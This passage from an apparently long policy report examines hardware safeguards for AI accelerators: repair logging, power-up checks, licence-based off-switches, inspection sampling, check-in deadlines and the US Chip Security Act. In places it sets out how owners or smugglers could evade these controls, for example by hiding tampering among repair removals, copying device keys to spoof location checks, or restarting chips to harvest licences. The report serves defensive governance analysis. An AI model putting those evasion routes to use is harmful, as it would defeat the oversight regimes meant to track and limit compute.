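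An owner could hide tampering among these removals fairly easily if the rate is high. Suppose an owner reported 500 accelerators as faulty over a year in order to alter them. At the highest rate, this would raise the number of removals by less than 6%, which could pass for a bad batch of memory. At the lowest rate, it would raise the number by half, and the authority should notice.

### A repair procedure

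The payment rules already cover most of what a repair procedure for accelerators would need.

1. Retire the credential. If the accelerator still runs, it erases its operating key and signs a final statement with its device key. If it doesn't, the authority revokes the operating key and assumes that a copy could still be inside. The PCI Security Standards Council warns that a device can retain keys in battery-backed memory for days or weeks after removal, so its rules require staff to delete them actively.
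2. Log the part. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PTS PIN Technical FAQs* (2021), a manual key-management log must contain at least the date and time, the item, the purpose, and the names and signatures of the people involved, as well as any serial numbers and numbers of tamper-evident packages. For an accelerator, the log should also list the other accelerators in the tray.
3. Seal and track it. Staff put the part in a numbered bag and send the number to the depot separately. The payment rules require companies to track devices during a return and to notify affected parties before sending them.
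4. Repair it. The depot records each component it replaces. If it replaces the whole package, the new one arrives with its own device key and goes through activation as a new chip.
5. Recheck it. An inspector compares the package with its factory measurements and the board with the repair record. The chip runs its power-up check and signs the result.
6. Activate it again. The chip generates a new operating key, and the authority links it to the old entry in the register, so that the history of repairs stays with the chip.

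An accelerator that nobody removed from its tray could skip some of these steps, but probably not the recheck. If anyone suspects an unauthorised alteration, the PCI Security Standards Council forbids loading new keys until an inspection gives assurance that there was none. This rule is strict for a data centre that is short of accelerators. But at an hour per inspection, 9,000 removals a year would need only four or five full-time inspectors, which is a small expense for a fleet worth billions of dollars, although the wait might cost more than the inspection.

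Some packages will be beyond repair. If one in five removed packages were scrapped (an invented figure), between 200 and 1,800 accelerators would leave the register each year, and an owner could falsely list a few dozen working ones as scrap. The payment rules require physical destruction under the control of two people when staff can't make the keys in a device unrecoverable. For accelerators, someone from outside the company should test each package listed as scrap and watch its destruction, even if its keys are gone, because a chip without keys might still be able to compute.

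### When the holder is the suspect

The payment rules work largely because the company that has the HSM wants to protect it. An assessor reads the company's procedures, interviews its staff and examines a sample of records. If the company wants to alter the hardware, its staff can write convincing false records. Requiring two people for each task doesn't help much if both report to the manager who ordered the alteration. The supplier may not be reliable either, since the Supermicro indictment accuses a co-founder and a sales manager of deceiving their own company's compliance staff.

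Outsiders therefore have to take on some of the duties. One of the two people at each inspection could work for the authority. The factory could send serial and seal numbers straight to the inspector, so that the holder isn't told which numbers a convincing replica would need, although anyone can read a serial number printed on the genuine box. The authority could own the seals, as nuclear inspectors do, and should make the final decision in a transport check.

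These measures still leave chips unwatched between inspections. An owner can work on a package for weeks in that time, and if the seal, the package and the power-up check show no sign of it afterwards, the authority will activate an altered chip. A permanent guard would prevent this at a large storage site, but posting one in every server room is hardly practical.

An operating credential that expires would limit diversion after activation. If each credential lasted 90 days and renewal required proof of location, a diverted accelerator would stop working within that time, provided that the owner couldn't bypass the lock or fake the location. However, the authority that issues the credentials could also shut down an honest owner's data centre by not renewing them, and a foreign buyer may not want to depend on the authority's goodwill every 90 days.

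## Is detection at the next power-up enough for governance?

An accelerator without power can't train or run a model. If it checks itself each time power returns, before it computes anything, it can catch an intrusion before anyone uses the altered chip. On this argument, it doesn't need an alarm that runs while the power is off, so its maker can leave out the battery and avoid the false alarms and ruined spares that come with it.

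Suppose an intruder alters an accelerator while it is unpowered. A battery-powered alarm reacts immediately, while a power-up check reacts when power returns. Both react before the chip would finish its first forbidden computation, so they can prevent it equally well, even if the accelerator spends three years in a warehouse between the tampering and the check. This isn't true of a bank's hardware security module, because the thief wants its keys, which work on any computer. The thief can use them before the module is powered up again, if it ever is.

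For an accelerator, the argument depends on four premises:

1. Nobody can forge the result of the check or remove the part that runs it.
2. The device key stayed secret during the off period.
3. A failed check stops the chip or reaches someone who will act on it.
4. Someone notices if a chip goes missing and never runs the check.

Each of these can fail, but the purposes of governance differ in which premise matters most.

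### What the check is for

| Purpose | Is a power-up check enough? | Decisive premise |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying past workloads | Yes, with occasional inspections | A failed check reaches someone who will act |
| Limiting future use | Only if the owner can't remove the lock | Nobody can remove the check |
| Confirming location | Only if nobody has copied the key | The device key stayed secret |
| Protecting keys and stored data | No | The device key stayed secret |
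| Accounting for every chip | No | Someone notices missing chips |

Verifying past workloads means checking an owner's claims about what the chips did, such as a claim that a company trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for this. The verifier only has to learn which chips' reports to distrust, and it doesn't matter much whether those chips keep working. Petrie and Aarne expect such an enclosure to be quicker and simpler to build than one that destroys the chip, and suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material. Data centres typically have cameras already.

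A verifier can also tolerate a few bad chips. If a company trains a model on 10,000 accelerators and 100 of them later fail the check, about 1% of the computation is in doubt. Someone who copies the key after the power goes off can't change records the verifier has already received, but records still on the accelerator are exposed, so the accelerator should send its records out regularly. With hourly reports, a sudden power cut puts at most an hour's records at risk.

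Promises about the future are harder to secure. A state might agree never to train a model above a certain size on its accelerators. If it later breaks the agreement openly, failing a check won't matter to it as long as the chips still compute. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the enclosure to disable the accelerator permanently before an intruder can get around the mechanism. A power-up check could also disable it, but only if the checker is still connected when power returns, and the intruder has the whole off period to disconnect it. Either a battery has to keep the response ready while the power is off, or the lock has to be embedded so deeply in the compute die that removing it ruins the chip.

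Detection at the next power-up isn't enough to confirm an accelerator's location if someone has copied its device key, because another computer can then answer the location check from the approved address. The power-up check on the real chip doesn't help, since the person who moved the chip has no reason to pass on the result. If the key hasn't been copied, waiting until power-up seems to be enough. The accelerator's location matters little while it can't compute, and when it starts up in the wrong country, it has to answer a location check, where the delay in its answer shows that it has been moved.

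Detection at the next power-up comes too late to protect keys and stored data. Drives in the same server may contain copies of the model weights, which, unlike keys, the authority cannot revoke once they are stolen. If an enclosure PUF keeps the data encrypted, the secrets are already safe, and detecting the intrusion later adds little.

A power-up check also can't account for chips that are never powered on again, so the authority needs another way to notice that they are missing.

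### How hostile is the owner?

Evidence of tampering deters only an owner who has something to lose by getting caught. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. These correspond to the three kinds of adversary that O'Gara and colleagues describe.

In a minimally adversarial setting, a signed power-up check may be enough with very few visits. Lasting evidence of tampering can also deter a covert adversary, provided that someone inspects for it. If a state has openly abandoned an agreement, a failed check gives the other parties no new information.

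CNAS sees tamper evidence as a promising and fairly feasible next step, and thinks it could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. Later chips would move towards full "tamper-proofing", making inspections less important. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden the hardware adequately.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that tamper evidence is the right standard in general, and takes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as its model. The IAEA can't stop a state from moving nuclear material, but its records, inspections and surveillance make it likely to find out. By the same reasoning, tampering with a chip should cost companies and well-funded private groups more than complying would, and should leave evidence if a state does it.

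The paper also argues that even a state could not edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time at a reasonable cost. That claim seems too strong for key theft, given the earlier estimate of what a hundred ion-beam machines could do, but more plausible for circuit editing. The paper presents a backdoor inserted by a state during design or manufacture as a greater concern, because it would be in an entire production run and a power-up check would miss it.

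The need for secrecy also limits covert adversaries, though perhaps less than one would hope. Petrie and Aarne expect the risk of whistleblowers to keep the group involved at a company small, but they also cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees worked on changes that let cars pass tests they should have failed.

### Requiring fresh permission

Petrie's embedded off-switches, the security blocks described earlier, start with no usage allowance at every power-up and keep the accelerator locked until they receive new licences. They do this without checking whether anyone has tampered with the chip, so an accelerator that an intruder has held for a year starts in the same locked state as one that has been off for a minute.

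Petrie calls this a "deadman's switch". The chip is designed to stop unless permission arrives, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet. Each permitted operation reduces the block's allowance by one, and at zero the block halts the logic it controls.

Because each licence answers one 128-bit random number, an intruder can reuse an old licence only if a block generates the same number again. Suppose there are a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, and every block receives two licences a day for five years. The authority will have issued 3.65 × 10¹³ licences, so the chance that a new random number matches any earlier one is

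3.65 × 10¹³ ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁵.

The authority's public key is part of the circuit's physical layout, so nobody can rewrite it while the chip is off. The private key that signs the licences stays with the authority. Petrie suggests keeping it in certified HSMs, with encrypted backups in several places, and requiring several parties to cooperate to use it. Anyone who stole this key could license any chip, and anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable all the chips. So the system may still rely on a battery and a mesh, but in a few guarded HSMs rather than in every accelerator.

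This design makes the timing argument much less fragile. It doesn't need a secret device key, and a chip that receives no licence stops even if nobody hears about a failed check. It still works only if nobody can remove the locks and the authority doesn't license smuggled chips by mistake.

Off periods can weaken some versions of the design. Petrie proposes adding a few blocks that use no cryptography, in case someone breaks the signature scheme. Each of these blocks shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and each licence reveals 50 of them. Petrie allows for about 100 licences in five years, which would reveal at most half the secret. An attacker who recorded all of those licences would have to guess about 25 bits to forge the next one, which would take roughly a year at one guess a second.

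This assumes that the chip rarely restarts, because every restart uses up a licence. A chip that restarted weekly would use 260 licences in five years. Allowing for overlaps, the attacker would then know about 73% of the secret and have 13 or 14 bits left to guess, which would take three to four hours. An owner could restart the chip on purpose to collect licences, so the authority would have to ration them. These blocks also store their secret in antifuses, which an intruder might read while the chip is off.

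Requiring permission at every restart also burdens honest owners. After a blackout, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators with 10,000 blocks each would need a billion licences. At a hypothetical rate of 10,000 signatures a second, the authority would take about 28 hours to issue them. It could instead sign one list of many random numbers, but each block would then need extra circuitry to check that its own number was on the list.

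*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that 40,000 transistors per block probably leave too little room for protection against voltage faults and against attackers who infer secrets from a circuit's power use. It classes hardware off-switches as still needing research and development, but says governments could start physical inspections now. It describes a milder RAND proposal in which an accelerator without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. An honest owner could still run tests on an unlicensed accelerator, but it would take 100 of them to match one licensed accelerator.

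### How many chips should inspectors examine?

Where tamper evidence has to do the work, someone must look for it. Suppose an owner has altered 100 of 10,000 accelerators, and inspectors choose 300 at random. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chips from n, the chance that they choose none of the altered ones is

C(9,900, 300) ÷ C(10,000, 300) ≈ 0.047,

or about 5%. A second round with a new random sample would reduce it to about 0.2%, as long as the altered chips were still there.

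The size of the sample depends heavily on how many chips the owner has altered.

| Altered chips among 10,000 | Inspections for a 95% chance of choosing at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 10 | About 2,590 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 1,000 | 29 |

Random inspection is therefore a good way to enforce a limit that an owner can evade only by altering many chips, but it is nearly useless against a thief who needs only one chip to steal a model.

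These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise only half, the chance of missing all 100 altered chips rises from 5% to about 22%, and they would need to examine about 600 chips to bring it back to 5%. If the alteration leaves no mark, examining more chips doesn't help.

The inspectors should choose serial numbers from the authority's register rather than pick boxes from a shelf. If an owner has moved 100 of 10,000 chips elsewhere, inspectors who pick from the shelf will only sample the 9,900 that remain. A sample of 300 serial numbers from the register should include three of the missing chips on average, and the owner has to explain where they are. The authority should treat a chip that the owner can't produce as a failed inspection. Otherwise the owner can claim it was lost, as Petrie and Aarne warn.

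### What does a check-in deadline reveal?

The authority could also require each chip to sign a fresh random number at least every 30 days. Suppose a chip signs on 1 March, and a smuggler steals it on 6 March and leaves it unpowered. On 31 March its next signature is overdue, and the authority sends someone to look. The missed deadline exposes the theft, but only after the smuggler has had a 25-day head start.

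If the smuggler copies the device key before the deadline, an ordinary computer can use it to sign the random number on 31 March and every month after that. The register still lists 10,000 chips as present, and the smuggler can use the stolen one for years.

| What happened to the chip | Does a signature arrive on time? | What would an inspector find? |
|---|---|---|
| It is running normally | Yes | The chip |
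| It is in storage without power | No | The chip in its box |
| A smuggler took it | No | An empty slot or a replica |
| A smuggler copied its key and took it | Yes | An empty slot or a replica |

A deadline for signatures raises a false alarm for every spare chip in storage, and it misses a stolen chip if someone is still signing with its key. An inspector can resolve both cases by visiting and connecting equipment directly to the chip, so that a distant computer can't respond in its place. If a smuggler had taken 100 chips and copied all their keys, no signature would be overdue, but a random sample of 300 serial numbers would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing chips.

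Petrie and colleagues describe a deadline that acts on the chip itself. The checking processor would have to install a firmware update regularly, perhaps every three months, or block the chip from operating. Using a copied key to answer from elsewhere wouldn't keep the stolen chip running. But if every chip accepts the same update, a smuggler can get a copy from any honest owner, so the deadline works against theft only if the update or its approval is specific to one chip. The chip would also need a battery-powered clock to keep the deadline running in storage.

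### How soon must someone notice?

The IAEA's timeliness goals set how quickly nuclear inspectors should detect a diversion. The goal is one month for material that could go into a weapon almost directly, such as separated plutonium, three months for the same kind of material in spent fuel, and one year for material such as low-enriched uranium. These periods reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts, so that inspectors can discover the diversion before the state finishes.

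The equivalent for accelerators depends on what the intruder wants. Copying a key might take a day or two per chip after some preparation, so monthly checks are far too infrequent to prevent it. Training a large model takes longer. Petrie and Aarne note that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 chips over 56 days. If someone diverted that many chips, a one-month detection deadline would reveal the loss before the training run finished, but a three-month deadline would not. With accelerators five times as fast, the same run would take about 11 days, so even a one-month deadline would be too long.

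Ordinary off periods can easily be longer than these deadlines. The lengths in this table are rough estimates.

| Off period | Likely length | Would it miss a 30-day deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Minutes | No |
| Air freight and customs | One to three weeks | Rarely |
| Sea freight | Four to eight weeks | Usually |
| Return for repair | About a month | Often |
| Storage | Months to years | Yes |

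A strict deadline therefore works for running accelerators but not for those in crates and warehouses, which need either in-person inspection or late activation. Inspectors don't need to check every chip. If a company keeps 5,000 spares, inspecting a random 290 each month gives a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 50 or more within about a month. At an hour per chip, that takes about 3,500 hours a year, or roughly two full-time inspectors.

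Chips are easier to safeguard than plutonium in one respect, because a stolen accelerator does nothing until someone supplies power and cooling. The training run in the example therefore can't begin during the off period. But chips are harder to detect in transit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a border guard can detect radioactive material with a sensor. An AI chip gives off no such signal, so the authority has to rely more on its register and inspections.

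### What would the Chip Security Act require?

The US Congress is close to passing a law on chip location. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying it out would cost $12 million through 2031.

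In early December 2026, the last senator whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources quoted by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet released or passed the defence bill, although it has passed one every year for half a century.

Eastland says the act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, lists three acceptable methods: inspections of facilities, sworn statements by companies, and signals that report the chip's position when it connects. The signals are reportedly the hardest to evade. A sworn statement depends on the honesty of the company that makes it,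 which is a weakness if that company is smuggling the chips.

The bill deals with tampering mainly by requiring companies to report it. Under the May 2025 text, published by the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga as *Chip Security Act* (2025), a company with an export licence must promptly tell the Commerce Department if it obtains "credible information" that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user, or has been the target of tampering or attempted tampering. Tampering includes efforts to disable or spoof the location check. An early text published by the House Select Committee on the CCP gave the department 180 days to impose this duty, and an August 2025 version from the House Rules Committee (2025) gave it a year.

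That duty doesn't require a chip to detect anything. A failed power-up check would probably count as credible information, but the exporter would have to report it only after learning of the result, and a foreign owner who had opened the package would have no reason to pass it on.

The bill does leave room for stronger protection later. According to PolicyRisk, the Commerce Department would have a year to assess further security mechanisms, including their resistance to tampering and the cost of circumventing them at scale. The House committee replaced the original wording in March, and the final text was still unpublished in early December, so the details of both provisions may have changed. Eastland's sources say the bill changed very little in the final negotiations.

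In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports a claim by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible. NVIDIA didn't respond to requests to confirm this.

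NVIDIA has since moved in that direction. At the end of November 2026, it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026) explains that each data-centre GPU is manufactured with a built-in digital certificate. While the server runs, the software collects readings such as temperature, power use and network delay, signs them with the GPU's built-in credentials and sends them to NVIDIA. Like any other location check, these reports depend on nobody having copied the key. They also stop whenever the GPU loses power, so they can't show whether an unpowered GPU is in a warehouse, on a ship or in a laboratory.

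Infobae points out that the act would only locate chips and couldn't disable those found in the wrong place. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to operate advanced processors and make each one verify its licence before it connects. A diverted accelerator would then need a licence to run, unless its new owner had removed the check while it was unpowered.
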